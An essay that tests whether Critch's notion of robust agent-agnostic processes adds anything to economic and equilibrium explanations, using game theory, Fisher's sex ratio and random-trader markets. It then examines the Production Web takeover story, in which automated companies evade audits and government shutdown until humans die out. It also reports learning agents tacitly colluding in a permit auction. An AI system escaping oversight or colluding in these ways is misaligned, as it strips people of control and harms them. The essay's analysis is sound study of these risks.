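# Whether robust agent-agnostic processes explain more than incentive and equilibrium analysis

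## What a robust agent-agnostic process is, and the two objections to it

A robust agent-agnostic process, or RAAP, is a process in a group of agents that tends to the same outcome whichever agents carry out which steps. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a company, a government or an AI system. The term comes from writing on the dangers of advanced AI. Much of that writing is about a single system that escapes its makers' control, and about technical ways to build the system so that it tries to do what they want. The RAAP concept is meant instead for disasters that many agents bring about together and none of them planned.

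Andrew Critch, a mathematician who has worked as a research scientist at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced the term in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, posted on the forum LessWrong on 31 March 2021. A "multipolar" future has several AI-enabled powers instead of one. In the post's stories, AI technology leads to human extinction, but no single person, organisation or machine causes it. The main story is about automated companies that trade with one another until they no longer need humans. The post set off a long argument in its comments, and *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites it.

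### A walk to a restaurant

Critch illustrates this with a group of people walking to a restaurant. The process is robust because if one of them is distracted for a moment, the rest keep going and the straggler takes steps to rejoin them. It is agent-agnostic because the group always has leaders and followers, but no particular person has to be either. People change places during the walk, and those at the front take more care over the route while those at the back tend to follow.

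A process can have one of these properties without the other. A guided walk is robust if the guide rounds up strays, but it isn't agent-agnostic, because it ends when the guide goes home. A line of people passing buckets to a fire is agent-agnostic, since anyone can stand anywhere in it, but it isn't robust if the water stops when one person leaves and nobody closes the gap.

Critch argues that, in the walk example, someone who wants to keep one person away from the restaurant may find it easier to talk the whole group out of going. He suspects that aligning or shutting down a particular AI system or company would likewise fail to avert some AI catastrophes, and might even be harder than changing the structure of society.

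The example is too weak to support that lesson, because everybody on the walk wants dinner. The group still arrives if the leader and a follower swap places, but not if the walkers are replaced by people who have already eaten. Aligning an AI system is a change of the second kind, because it alters what an agent is trying to do. Critch's lesson holds only for processes whose outcome survives changes in what the participants want, which is a much stronger property than the one his example has.

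A control loop, meaning feedback that pushes a process back on course after a disturbance, might supply the stronger property. With a thermostat, for example, the boiler works harder when someone opens a window, and the room stays at about the same temperature. On the walk, the loop is the straggler who sees the gap and closes it. Critch argues that competitive pressure can act as such a loop in an economy. Companies that produce slowly lose ground to companies that produce fast, so automation advances whether the companies automate their managers or their engineers first. Anyone who has found such a loop can predict certain features of the future without knowing in detail how they will come about, and can look for ways to weaken the loop. Critch warns against treating the process itself as an agent. He also insists that some of these processes are good, such as the routines that keep high-reliability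 organisations running (organisations that do dangerous work with very few accidents).

In this account, whether such a process arises depends on the structure of the interaction. Critch therefore calls preventing bad processes a problem of mechanism design. In mechanism design, economists look for rules under which people who pursue their own ends produce the result the designer wants. A standard example is an auction in which bidders do best by bidding what the item is worth to them.

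Critch treats the agent-agnostic description as compatible with descriptions in terms of agents, much as chemistry and biology can both describe the human body. If one of his stories came true, an observer could report that many agents together destroyed humanity, each with a significant part in it and none chiefly responsible. The observer could equally report that competitive pressure to produce gradually excluded humans from control of the world and then from existence. The first description suggests giving all the agents strong preferences against human extinction, and the second suggests lowering the competitive pressure and introducing more cooperative ways of interacting. Critch considers both remedies "arguably necessary", and grants that the second needs more work on what a tolerable level of pressure would be.

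The comparison is fair, and it sets a demanding standard. Biology is worth studying alongside chemistry because it makes predictions that nobody would reach by tracking molecules, such as that each child of two carriers of a recessive disease has a one in four chance of inheriting it. Being consistent with chemistry doesn't count against biology, but it wouldn't be enough reason to study it either.

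Thomas Krendl Gilbert, whom Critch thanks for input on the concept, gave a more definite version in the comments, writing as tkgilbert. He uses "agent-agnostic" for settings in which roles, such as producer or consumer in a market, explain the decisive choices better than particular agents do. An investigator would then ask whether the market has monopolies, where regulation fits in, whether the regulated firms are likely to capture their regulators, and whether unions exist. What any one firm may do is not enough to explain the failure. Defining the process by roles helps with the problem of the walkers who have already eaten. A role usually comes with incentives, which pass to whoever takes it over. A new chief executive may have gentler motives than the last one, but the same bonus scheme and threat of dismissal will still encourage the old behavior.

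### The terms economists already have

Economics and game theory routinely study incentives that attach to a position, so it helps to know their standard terms before judging whether the new one adds anything to them.

A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no participant gains by changing only their own choice. An externality is a harm or benefit to people other than the one who chose the action, as when a factory's smoke dirties the neighbours' washing. Selection occurs when behaviours spread because those who show them survive or grow faster, whether or not anyone intends it. A bargaining failure occurs when parties do not reach an agreement that they would all prefer to having none.

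In AI safety, single-agent alignment means making one AI system try to do what its principal wants, where the principal is the person or body the system acts for. The 2021 debate mostly calls this intent alignment, or single-single alignment (one system, one principal).

The prisoner's dilemma illustrates most of these ideas. In this game, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. Suppose two firms use AI to run their businesses. Each can keep human checks on its AI, which is slower, or skip them. In the table, the first number in each cell is firm A's payoff and the second is firm B's. The numbers are invented, and only their order and spacing matter.

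| | Firm B keeps checks | Firm B skips checks |
|---|---|---|
| Firm A keeps checks | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Firm A skips checks | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its checks, A gets 4 by skipping and 3 by keeping. If B skips, A gets 2 by skipping and 1 by keeping. So A skips either way, and B does too for the same reason. Both skipping is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it gives each firm 2, although both would get 3 if they kept their checks. A firm that skips gains one point and its rival loses two, and the rival's loss is the externality. The table does not include any harm to the public.

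Perfect single-agent alignment does not solve the firms' problem. If each firm asked a perfectly faithful AI adviser which choice had the higher payoff, the adviser would truthfully recommend skipping the checks. (Better alignment might make the checks less necessary, but that would change the payoffs, and the firms would be playing a different game.) An agreement they can enforce, or a rule from outside, does solve it. A fine of more than one point for skipping is enough, and is a simple example of mechanism design. With a fine of 1.5, a firm whose rival keeps its checks gets 2.5 by skipping and 3 by keeping its own, and a firm whose rival skips gets 0.5 by skipping and 1 by keeping.

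This small game already has much of what Critch describes. Swapping the two firms changes nothing, because the table is symmetrical. If one firm keeps its checks for a while, by mistake or out of conscience, it can gain a point by going back to skipping. But changing the firms' motives can change the outcome. Suppose each firm values a point for its rival at *w* points of its own. Skipping then gains a firm 1 point but takes 2 from its rival, which the firm counts as a loss of 2*w*. If *w* is greater than one half, both firms therefore keep their checks, even without a fine or a treaty.

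Selection can restore the trap. Suppose many firms meet at random, and each grows in proportion to the points it earns. A considerate firm, which keeps its checks, earns 3 points when it meets another considerate firm and 1 when it meets a firm that skips them. A skipper earns 4 when it meets a considerate firm and 2 when it meets another skipper. Whatever the mixture, skippers earn one point more on average, so their share of the market rises even if no considerate firm changes its mind. An outcome that rests on selection may therefore survive a change in preferences that could end it if it rested only on choices, provided that some firms still skip checks and nothing stops them from growing. The speed of the shift depends on the size of the skippers' advantage.

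### Too vague to be wrong

The strongest form of the vagueness objection is a reconstruction from narrower complaints. It holds that Critch's definition doesn't specify which outcome counts, which replacements of agents the outcome must survive, or how large a disturbance the process must recover from, so the concept will fit almost any trend after the fact. For example, a defender can call the process robust if automation advances, and can always reply that a second robust process cancelled the first if a law or a strike halts it.

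One commenter, who liked the post and expected to use the idea, came close to this by asking for a study of just one such process, covering its causes, the evidence that it exists, and its bearing on particular accounts of AI danger. The commenter named three candidates: the competitive pressure to produce, a general push towards goals that are easy to measure, and stronger incentives to build powerful systems than to reflect on their use. The commenter also suggested that these might form a web, with no "single true RAAP" behind the stories. Critch's reply addressed other parts of the comment. The request was a good one, because without some rule for telling one process from three, it is hard to say what evidence for any of them would look like.

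The word "robust" also caused trouble. Critch wondered in the post whether "resilient" would be better and asked readers for their views. One answered that in everyday speech a robust thing is hard to change, whereas a resilient thing recovers after a change, and proposed saying that outcomes are robust because processes are resilient. The distinction affects how to intervene. A boulder stays where it is because it is heavy, so moving it takes a harder push. A thermostat holds a temperature by correcting errors, so the way to make the room colder is to turn down the dial rather than open a window. Critch's advice to look for control loops fits only the second kind of stability, but his definition covers both. Gilbert's clarification raises another difficulty, since he speaks of "path-dependent behaviors", which depend on what happened earlier, while Critch's stories are supposed to end in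 the same place by different paths. Both can be true if the route depends on history and the destination does not, but neither of them says this explicitly.

A later reviewer, who called Critch's post one of the most important ever written on its subject, objected that almost all its scenarios assume a large part of the economy always makes the most efficient change available. The reviewer noted that big companies can stay inefficient for a long time and that customers can revolt. This objection questions how strong the control loop is, and the concept includes no estimate of that strength.

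However, the objection only rules out using the term without specifying an outcome, an exchange, a disturbance and a loop. A definition doesn't have to be falsifiable, as long as the concept can be used in falsifiable claims. For example, "Competition between delivery firms will remove human dispatchers within ten years, whichever firm moves first and even if half the owners would rather keep them" is a falsifiable claim about a robust agent-agnostic process, and it specifies all four.

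### Nothing that economics lacks

The second objection is that the concept is clear enough once the missing details are filled in, but redundant. Competition drives out those who bear costs that their rivals avoid, and individually sensible choices add up to a result that nobody wants. Economists had names and models for both long before 2021. This objection is also a reconstruction, but much of the material for it comes from Critch.

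Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments that the story of the automated companies took for granted what ought to count as a serious bargaining failure among the machines. Critch agreed that bargaining has failed when all the parties keep up an arrangement that every one of them dislikes. He had thought this an obvious reading of the stories, and said he should have used the phrase "bargaining failure" more often. He also described the companies' pursuit of profit as part of a tragedy of the commons, in which many users ruin a shared resource because each bears only a fraction of the damage they do. Later he likened the overall effect to a prisoner's dilemma. He told another critic that he considered work on these processes important, necessary and neglected, but not a "new kind of research", and that he hoped the concept would help people notice structure in systems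 of many agents. Gilbert thought the most likely route to disaster was "particular forms of market failure" that might call for new grounds for antitrust action against AI firms.

Later work on the same dangers makes considerable progress using the older vocabulary of game theory. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) classifies the failures of multi-agent systems by whether people want the agents to cooperate, as in a collective action problem, or compete, as in a market, and by whether the agents' objectives are identical, partly overlapping or completely opposed. These distinctions are familiar in game theory, and the classification does not depend on a notion of agent-agnosticism.

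Critch's concessions are about novelty, though, and an old idea can still be worth naming. He argues that this one is. His post credits several predecessors, including Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria*, on how societies get stuck with bad arrangements, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's notion of "structural risk", meaning danger that comes from the relationship between agents rather than from any one of them. He complains that "structural risk" draws little attention to the control loops that make such processes persist. Others had already written of "market forces" running an economy without humans, but he also wanted to stress that it hardly matters who takes which step. A game-theoretic model starts from a list of players, their options and their payoffs. Someone forecasting the effects of AI often does not know the players yet, so a reason to think that the list matters little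 would be useful.

The objection that economics already covers all this is also questionable, because game theory is so flexible that a competent modeller can write down a game for nearly any outcome after the event. If that were enough to make a concept redundant, the charge of vagueness would apply to the standard tools too. The objection has force only when somebody can point to a particular model, with independently plausible assumptions, that predicts the outcome.

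It is hard to answer both objections at once, because making the concept more precise makes it look more like a known model, and moving it away from known models makes it harder to test. The definition alone cannot settle whether some version of the concept avoids both problems, so the concept has to be judged on cases, using four questions for each.

A robust agent-agnostic process is defined by the claim that its outcome would stay the same if its agents were exchanged. This claim needs two tests, one in which the agents trade places and one in which their motives change. In the restaurant walk, the outcome stays the same when the agents trade places but not when their motives change.

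Does a standard model already yield the outcome? Answering yes requires a specific model. For the two firms that skip their checks, the model in the table yields the outcome.

Whether perfect single-agent alignment would prevent a disaster affects what safety researchers should work on. A second reviewer of the post agreed that it describes real problems unrelated to agency, but said that the biggest problems are about agency and called the post "a distraction from them". If aligned systems would have averted a particular disaster, the reviewer's complaint holds for that case, however many companies were involved. The answer can also depend on whom a system is aligned with, since it may faithfully serve a company's board without serving the public.

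Critch promises that the agent-agnostic description adds both a prediction and a remedy. The fair comparison is with an analyst who has the standard model but has never heard of the concept. In the case of the two firms, such an analyst misses nothing, because they can work out from the payoffs that both firms will skip their checks and what fine would stop them.

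## Sex ratios and random traders, two older explanations that do not depend on who acts

Explanations that leave out who did what are much older than Critch's post. The philosopher Elliott Sober named one class of them in *Equilibrium explanation* (1983). An equilibrium explanation shows that a system would have reached its present state from many starting points and by many routes, so it can leave out the route the system actually took. Sober's example is the biologist R. A. Fisher's 1930 account of why so many species have about as many males as females. Economists have explanations of the same general form, and one of them comes with an experiment that changed the traders while keeping the market the same.

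### Why the sexes are about equal in number

People had been trying to explain the sex ratio for two centuries before Fisher. According to Sober, John Arbuthnot noted that slightly more boys than girls are born each year and thought intelligent design explained this better than chance. Darwin made an evolutionary suggestion in 1871 and withdrew it three years later. Carl Düsing published a mathematical model in 1884, and Fisher built on the idea. Unlike Arbuthnot's explanation, which rests entirely on one agent and his purposes, Fisher's does not depend on anyone's purposes.

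If a population of 40 males and 60 females produces 100 offspring, males average 100/40 = 2.5 offspring each and females 100/60, or about 1.67, because every offspring has one father and one mother. A couple with four sons can expect 10 grandchildren, and a couple with four daughters only 6.7. If the tendency to have sons is inherited, it spreads, and the share of males rises. With 60 males and 40 females, daughters bring more grandchildren than sons. At 50 of each, sons and daughters both bring two grandchildren on average, and selection no longer favours either.

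With *m* males, *f* females and *N* offspring, a couple that has a son instead of a daughter changes its expected number of grandchildren by *N/m − N/f*. This is a control loop with a calculable strength. The gain from a son is 0.83 grandchildren when the ratio of males to females is 40 to 60, and 0.08 when it is 49 to 51, so the pull toward an equal ratio weakens as the gap closes.

The model determines the population's sex ratio but not the ratio within each family. At an even ratio, half the couples could have only sons and the other half only daughters, and swapping the two groups would not affect the population. If males were scarce before, it also does not matter which families had the extra sons that made the ratio even.

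Fisher's conclusion depends on conditions, two of which Sober lists in a textbook. Mating must be random, and couples must differ in the mix of sons and daughters they produce. If all couples had the same tendency, selection could not change the sex ratio. If brothers mated only with their own sisters, extra sons would compete with one another for the same mates, and a mother would have more grandchildren by producing one son and many daughters. Fisher also considered parental expenditure, meaning the resources parents use to raise their young. If a son takes twice the resources of a daughter, parents do equally well with either sex only when a son gives them twice as many grandchildren, so the population settles at one male for every two females.

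These conditions make the model testable. An even ratio among humans is weak evidence for it, because the father's sex chromosomes would produce roughly half of each sex anyway. Stronger evidence would be a shift in the predicted direction in species that break one of the conditions. Testing this does not require knowing how the sex ratio is inherited. Sober points out that Fisher had no evidence of genes for the sex ratio, and argues that finding them would be relevant to the explanation but not strictly necessary.

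Philosophers disagree about whether an explanation like this is causal. Rice (2013) argues in *Moving Beyond Causes* that many such models are highly idealised and do not accurately represent the causes at work. Penido accepts that more causal information does not always improve an explanation, but holds that every explanation needs some. Critch's proposal is compatible with either view, because it requires only that some causal details, such as which families had sons, make no difference to the outcome.

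### Firms that survive and shoppers on a budget

Armen Alchian (1950) brought selection into economics in a similar role with *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*. He argued that economists could predict how an industry would respond to a change without assuming that anyone in it maximises profit. Firms that make profits survive and firms that make losses disappear, whether the result came from reasoning or luck. In his illustration, thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they have picked at random, and only one of the roads has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving later. If the stations were on a different road, the remaining traffic would be there instead, even though no traveller had changed course.

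Alchian's more practical example is a rise in wages, which can change how much labour an industry uses even if every businessman tells a survey that he has not adjusted his workforce. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a labour-heavy firm uses 10 hours of work and $100 of capital per unit, and a machine-heavy firm uses 5 hours and $160. At $10 an hour, their unit costs are $200 and $210. At $15 an hour, they are $250 and $235. The labour-heavy firm now has the higher costs and may go out of business. If it does, the industry will use less labour per unit even though neither firm changed its methods.

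Alchian wrote that individual motivation and foresight are "sufficient" for such results but "not necessary", though he did not claim that they are absent from real business. He also warned against treating survival as evidence of skill, using an example from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when its scores are level again. After ten years about a hundred pairs would still be playing, and an observer who met only those pairs might well think they had a special method.

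Alchian was also cautious about how far selection goes. Selection can only act on what firms actually try, so the survivors may be far from the best possible firm. And a firm needs only a profit to survive, not the largest possible profit, so an inefficient firm can last if its competitors are inefficient too. One reviewer of Critch's post objected that big companies stay inefficient for years. Alchian's version of selection allows for that, but it gives only the direction of change, not its speed or extent. Speed is crucial to arguments that the people who save most will end up owning nearly everything.

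In 1962 Gary Becker derived another standard prediction, that demand falls when price rises, without assuming rational choice. For consumers, he did not need selection either. His shoppers choose at random among the combinations of goods that use up their budget. In Peck's (2006) algebra, a shopper with income *I* spends a random share *α* on a good with price *p* and buys *αI/p* of it. If all shares are equally likely, the average share is one half and average demand is *I/2p*. With $100 to spend, shoppers buy 10 units on average at a price of $5, and 5 units at a price of $10. One shopper may buy more after the price goes up, but a large crowd will buy less. A rational shopper who liked to spend half of any income on the good would have the same demand curve.

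Becker's result weakens the case for treating a falling demand curve as evidence that shoppers weigh up prices. The blog post *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) argues that he showed more than he wanted to. He meant to defend standard economics against the complaint that people aren't rational, by showing that its market-level predictions hold anyway. But if the predictions hold however people decide, they rest on institutions that, for example, stop consumers from spending more than they have and producers from running losses forever. Different institutions would then lead to a different economics. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* also finds the defence weak. Similarly, if competition between AI companies leads to the outcome their incentives would predict, that is not by itself evidence that the incentives caused it.

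### A market of random traders

In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder published an experiment that comes close to replacing the agents in the way Critch's definition requires. Six buyers and six sellers traded units of an unnamed good. For each unit traded, the buyer earned its private value to them minus the price, and the seller earned the price minus their private cost. They traded in a continuous double auction, in which buyers can call out bids and sellers can call out asking prices at any time, and a trade takes place when a bid equals or exceeds an asking price.

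Gode and Sunder ran some markets with graduate business students as traders and others with computer programs that picked prices at random between 1 and 200, without using memory, learning or market information. They called these programs "zero-intelligence" traders. Unconstrained programs could name any price in that range, even one that would bring a loss. Constrained programs could not bid more than a unit's value to the buyer or ask less than its cost to the seller, which Gode and Sunder treated as a budget constraint.

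Efficiency here is the traders' total gains divided by the largest total possible. *Zero intelligence in economics and finance* (Ladley, 2012) reports that both the students and the constrained programs came close to 99% across five patterns of supply and demand. The unconstrained programs reached around 90% or less, and their prices did not settle.

Sunder (2023), in *The importance of structural rationality*, describes how the experiment came about. After the stock market crash of 1987, which the press blamed on computer trading, he began teaching a course on trading programs at Carnegie Mellon University. His students first traded by hand, and prices soon settled near the range of $82 to $86 that theory predicted. Then they wrote programs to trade for them. The programs differed widely from one another and from the way the students had traded, but prices settled in the same range, with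 more volatility. When the students asked their teacher for a program to compete against, Sunder and Gode wrote the constrained random strategy, which takes one line of code. Twelve copies of it also brought prices close to the predicted range. Sunder and Gode assumed this was due to a bug and spent months looking for it.

Refusing to trade at a loss is not enough to make a market efficient. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* (Tubaro, 2009) illustrates this with a small example. Buyers will pay at most 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 for five units, and sellers will accept at least 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9. The competitive equilibrium price, at which buyers want exactly as many units as sellers offer, lies between 5 and 6. At that price three units are traded, for a total gain of 24 − 9 = 15. If the buyer at 10 instead trades with the seller at 9, the buyer at 8 with the seller at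 7, and so on down, nobody loses, but the five trades together gain only 5. An efficient market has to exclude the two buyers who value the good least and the two sellers with the highest costs.

Most of this comes from the auction's rule that the highest bid comes first. A buyer who bids at random between 0 and 10 will beat one who bids at random between 0 and 2 nine times in ten. Sunder also reports a minimum efficiency for random bidding, which a short calculation explains. Suppose one unit is for sale, one buyer values it at 1, and a great many others value it at *b*, which is less than 1. All of them bid at random up to their values. The highest rival bid will be almost exactly *b*, so the buyer who values the unit at 1 loses it with probability *b*, and each loss wastes 1 − *b*. The average waste is *b*(1 − *b*), which is never more than one quarter, so efficiency never falls below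 75%. The waste is limited because the rivals who would waste the most by winning seldom win, though none of the bidders is aware of this. Letting sellers name prices as well raises the minimum to 81%, whereas handing out the unit at random could bring efficiency close to zero.

The findings about prices are less secure than those about efficiency. *Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among random traders can differ significantly from the equilibrium price when supply and demand are asymmetric. In an extreme case, every seller has a cost of 50 and together they offer more than buyers want. Competition should bring the price down to 50, because each seller would rather undercut the others than sell nothing. But constrained random sellers never ask for less than 50 and usually ask for much more, so their average price has to be higher. Cliff and Bruten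 gave their own traders a simple form of learning, and the results came significantly closer to those of humans. Othman (2008) considers their analysis of the probabilities flawed, but the extreme case does not depend on it.

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, deny that the random traders' prices converge. They found a typical standard deviation of 8.53 in simulations with constrained random traders and 1.70 in sessions with people. Part of the disagreement is over what "converge" means. Within a trading period, the buyers with high values and the sellers with low costs tend to trade first and drop out. This narrows the range of possible prices, so the last trades usually fall near the equilibrium. The wide swings return in the next period, whereas people learn the equilibrium price and keep trading near it.

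Gjerstad and Shachat's other objection is that the constraint in the experiment comes from the traders, who refuse to trade at a loss. An exchange can stop a buyer from spending money she does not have, but it has no record of what the good is worth to her. To keep her from ever bidding above that value, they write, the organisers would have to question her about it and confiscate any extra cash. Tubaro agrees that refusing to trade at a loss takes more than zero intelligence.

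They are right, and the objection limits the result. Efficiency stays high when random traders replace clever ones, but not when the replacements accept losses, much as the group in Critch's example won't reach the restaurant if its members have already eaten. Over longer periods, selection might remove traders who accept losses even though the auction rules don't, since a trader who keeps buying at a loss eventually runs out of money. But the computer sessions lasted 30 seconds, and no trader went bankrupt in them.

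Incentives still matter to each trader, even where they have little effect on efficiency. In *Evaluating the Stability of Non-Adaptive Trading in Continuous Double Auctions*, Wright and Wellman started from equilibria among a small set of zero-intelligence strategies. They then searched a much wider set using reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training, and found strategies that earned more. So a market can come close to competitive equilibrium without being in a Nash equilibrium.

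### What this leaves for the newer concept

Explanations by incentives rely on what each agent stands to gain, explanations by equilibrium on a state that a system stays in or returns to, and explanations by selection on which behaviours survive and spread. One case can involve several of these. The two firms that skip their safety checks are in an equilibrium created by incentives, while Fisher's population reaches an equilibrium through selection. Alchian's travellers are also under selection, but they never reach an equilibrium if the petrol stations keep moving. For Becker's shoppers and the random traders, limits on what people can or will do explain much of what economists usually attribute to incentives.

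| Case | What produces the outcome | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Two firms skip their checks | Each firm gains by skipping | A fine, or firms that care enough about each other |
| Even sex ratio | The rarer sex has more offspring per head | Sons that cost more to raise than daughters |
| Industry uses less labour after wages rise | Firms with higher costs disappear | A subsidy that keeps those firms alive |
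| Random shoppers buy less at higher prices | Fixed budgets | Incomes that rise along with prices |
| Random traders reach high efficiency | Refusal of losses, and priority for the best offers | Traders who accept losses |

Incentive analysis does not cover everything Critch's concept describes, because four of the five cases in the table work without anyone pursuing a larger gain. It is much harder to reject the complaint that the concept is redundant because economics already covers this ground. Alchian's economist does not know the travellers and does not need to, and Critch has the same position in mind for someone forecasting the effects of AI. Sunder describes markets as having characteristics "largely robust to significant variations in the behavior of participating agents". Mousavi and Sunder (2023) extend the idea to organisations, suggesting that outcomes may emerge from structure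 even among agents with no strategy, and may withstand some variation in how individuals behave. This is very close to Critch's definition, and it grew out of work from 1993.

The older explanations also suggest remedies. A reader of Alchian would redirect the traffic by moving the petrol stations rather than by reasoning with the drivers. So an analyst who knows this literature already has the kinds of prediction and remedy that Critch promises, as well as the conditions under which the outcome would be different, which his definition leaves out.

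A general term for all these cases could still be useful early on. When an industry keeps moving the same way through several changes of leadership, there is reason to look beyond the leaders' motives, even before knowing what to look for. But the term hinders the search if it stops there, because the remedies in the table are not interchangeable. If firms skip their checks only because of incentives, enough considerate owners can end the problem, but they cannot if selection lets less considerate rivals outgrow them.

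## The Production Web and its three versions

The Production Web is Critch's name for the network of automated companies in his main story. It isn't supported by a model, as Fisher's sex ratios are, or by an experiment, as the random traders are, so the case for its robustness rests on the story's plot and Critch's variations on it.

### The story

In the first version described in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, AI researchers publish an algorithm that combines language processing with planning, and rival technology companies use it to build management software. The software analyses a company's cash flow, work processes and internal communications, and recommends more profitable decisions. Managers find they can let it direct their staff and even settle some staff conflicts. It spreads through nearly every industry and replaces managers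 at various levels, sometimes including chief executives. Companies that make little use of it fall behind.

Highly automated companies close deals faster and negotiate more creatively, so they develop an economy by trading with each other. They work in materials, property, construction and utilities, and they are joined by a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can build almost anything from the right materials. Together, these companies can operate without input from anyone else. One of them develops software that does engineering, including upgrading the management software. Within a few years, most of the companies have replaced all their human workers, who leave with generous retirement packages.

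Each company now roughly maximises production in its own sector. Its real objectives lie in a large, opaque set of numerical parameters, which developers tuned early on for productive business practices. Goods are plentiful and very cheap. Human-run banks are too slow for the companies, which switch to purely digital currencies, and regulators can no longer trace payments for an audit. Even worried board members can't tell whether the companies serve people or merely keep them content. Suing the companies is nearly hopeless because antitrust policy follows the consumer welfare standard, under which courts look for harm to consumers, and consumers are getting bargains.

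By the time people agree that the companies' goals are incompatible with human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs. The companies no longer have to keep anyone content. They gradually use up or destroy resources that people need but machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans are extinct.

Critch then changes some of the details.

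| | Version 1a | Version 1b | Version 1c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work that companies automate first | Management | Engineering | Management |
| How the companies handle money | They bypass banks with digital currencies | As in 1a | They use banks that have automated themselves |
| How governments lose their grip | They lose the trail of payments | As in 1a | They demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules and the rest follow or decline |

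In version 1c, some people also ask their governments to shut the web down. The governments find no way to do so without a civil war against the companies and the people who depend on them.

In all three versions, automation increases, human control shrinks and humanity dies out. Critch identifies the competitive pressure to produce as the process behind them all. He says it doesn't matter how or when banks and governments fall behind the companies, "only that they fall behind eventually".

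Critch's agent-focused explanation suggests giving every agent a strong preference against human extinction. Developers might, for example, build management software that turns down a deal for a region's last farmland. His agent-agnostic explanation suggests lowering the competitive pressure. Governments might agree that no company may complete deals faster than human auditors can follow them, so that no company loses business by waiting. Critch notes that this second kind of remedy would require finding out what the parties in each industry need to see before they accept a new arrangement as more cooperative than the old one.

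### The same events as economics

Existing economic concepts explain much of the plot. Suppose each of 1,000 companies can earn an extra $1 million a year by automating its management. Each company that does so also makes the economy harder for people to supervise, which does $3 million of harm, spread equally over the owners of all 1,000 companies. The owners of any one company bear only $3,000 of the harm it does, so automating leaves them $997,000 better off. Automating is therefore a dominant choice, meaning the best one whatever the others do. But when all 1,000 companies automate, each company's owners gain $1 million and lose $3 million. The loss of human control is an externality, and charging each company more than $997,000 for automating would prevent it.

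Deregulation in version 1c has the same structure, with countries in place of companies. A country that relaxes its rules gets all the extra growth but bears only part of the extra danger, so its neighbours have a reason to relax theirs. A treaty could do for countries what the charge does for companies. The race may not be to the bottom, though. Critch cites policy research on races to the top and to the middle, which also have precedents.

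Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, extend this reading to many of the standard examples of AI catastrophe, which they argue are variations on the tragedy of the commons. They propose charging AI agents for the harm they do to others. Before each step, every agent reports how much it values each combination of actions the agents could take. The agents then take the combination with the highest total reported value, and each pays an amount equal to the value the others lose because it takes part.

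Suppose an automated company wants a valley for a factory that would be worth 100 to it. Thirty farming families value the valley as farmland at 4 each, or 120 together, so they keep it. If the factory were worth 150, the company would get the valley and pay 120. Exaggerating does not help the company, because if it reported 150 when the factory was worth only 100, it would pay 120 and lose 20.

The paper's worked example has two oil refineries. When pollution is free, both run at full capacity, together earning $40 million a day and doing about $57.5 million of damage. With a charge of $190 per ton of greenhouse gas, one cuts its output by over a third and the other by about half. Their emissions fall by roughly 90%, and they still earn about $17 million after paying for all the remaining damage.

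A government could instead cap emissions and auction permits. Ng and colleagues had two simple learning programs bid for 15,000 permits a day on behalf of the refineries. When rewarded for the refineries' joint profit, the programs learned to collude and drove the average price to zero. They did this without explicit communication, only by observing how many permits each held. The seller lost its revenue, but emissions did not rise because the number of permits stayed the same. A cap may also suit the Production Web better than a charge. If people lose control only when the 800th company automates, the first 799 do no harm until then, and it would be very hard to say what each of them should pay.

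Ng and colleagues acknowledge that these schemes have limits. Their argument requires a more or less level playing field, and it fails if one agent's welfare dominates everyone else's. They also see no fundamental way to enforce the payments on powerful AI agents outside platforms built for the purpose. Both problems arise in the second half of Critch's story. If the thirty families became so poor that they could offer only 20 for the valley, the factory would get it even though the scheme was working as designed. Regulators also can't collect a charge from companies whose payments they can't trace.

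Standard economics therefore explains the adoption and spread of the software, the weakening of supervision and the competition between countries. The simple models above do not explain how software tuned for good business came to pursue production for its own sake, how the companies escaped the governments that enforce property and contracts, or why the owners of the factories end up without food. Economists also have models of managers who pursue their own ends at the owners' expense, but in those models the disaster would come from disloyal managers, which is a failure of single-agent alignment. The agent-agnostic description does not fill the gaps either, because competitive pressure can explain why the companies produce so much but not who gets the output.

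### What three versions can show

Critch wrote all three versions to end alike, so they illustrate what it would mean for an outcome to survive a change in the order of events, but they are not evidence that this outcome would survive it. By contrast, Sunder and Gode's random traders could have sent prices anywhere, and the result surprised the experimenters. Critch suggests that readers who can easily imagine the stories probably find the market forces behind them fairly realistic. But it is just as easy to imagine a version in which governments keep the electricity grid in public hands and cut off any company that refuses an audit.

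The claim of robustness also combines two claims, that extinction is equally probable in each version and that this probability is high. If extinction is equally likely whether companies automate management or engineering first, the process is to that extent agent-agnostic. This holds whether both probabilities are 90% or both are 1%, but the process has a robust tendency towards extinction only if they are 90%. Comparing versions can at best support the claim that the probabilities are equal.

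One of Paul Christiano's objections in the comments concerns the other claim. He thought that competition would most obviously do harm through war, or through a race for resources in space with insecure property rights, and that the differences between Critch's stories had little bearing on how likely these were. If he is right, the order of automation is indeed irrelevant, but the stories vary the wrong things. Varying who controls the armed forces, or whether shareholders can still dismiss a chief executive, would be more informative. Critch answered that harm from competition was central to his picture, so he did not read this as a counterargument. Elsewhere in the comments he gave at least a 10% chance that two or more cultures would gradually give up control of their technology until humans died out. That figure is low for a robust tendency, unless he also thinks the competition may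 well not happen.

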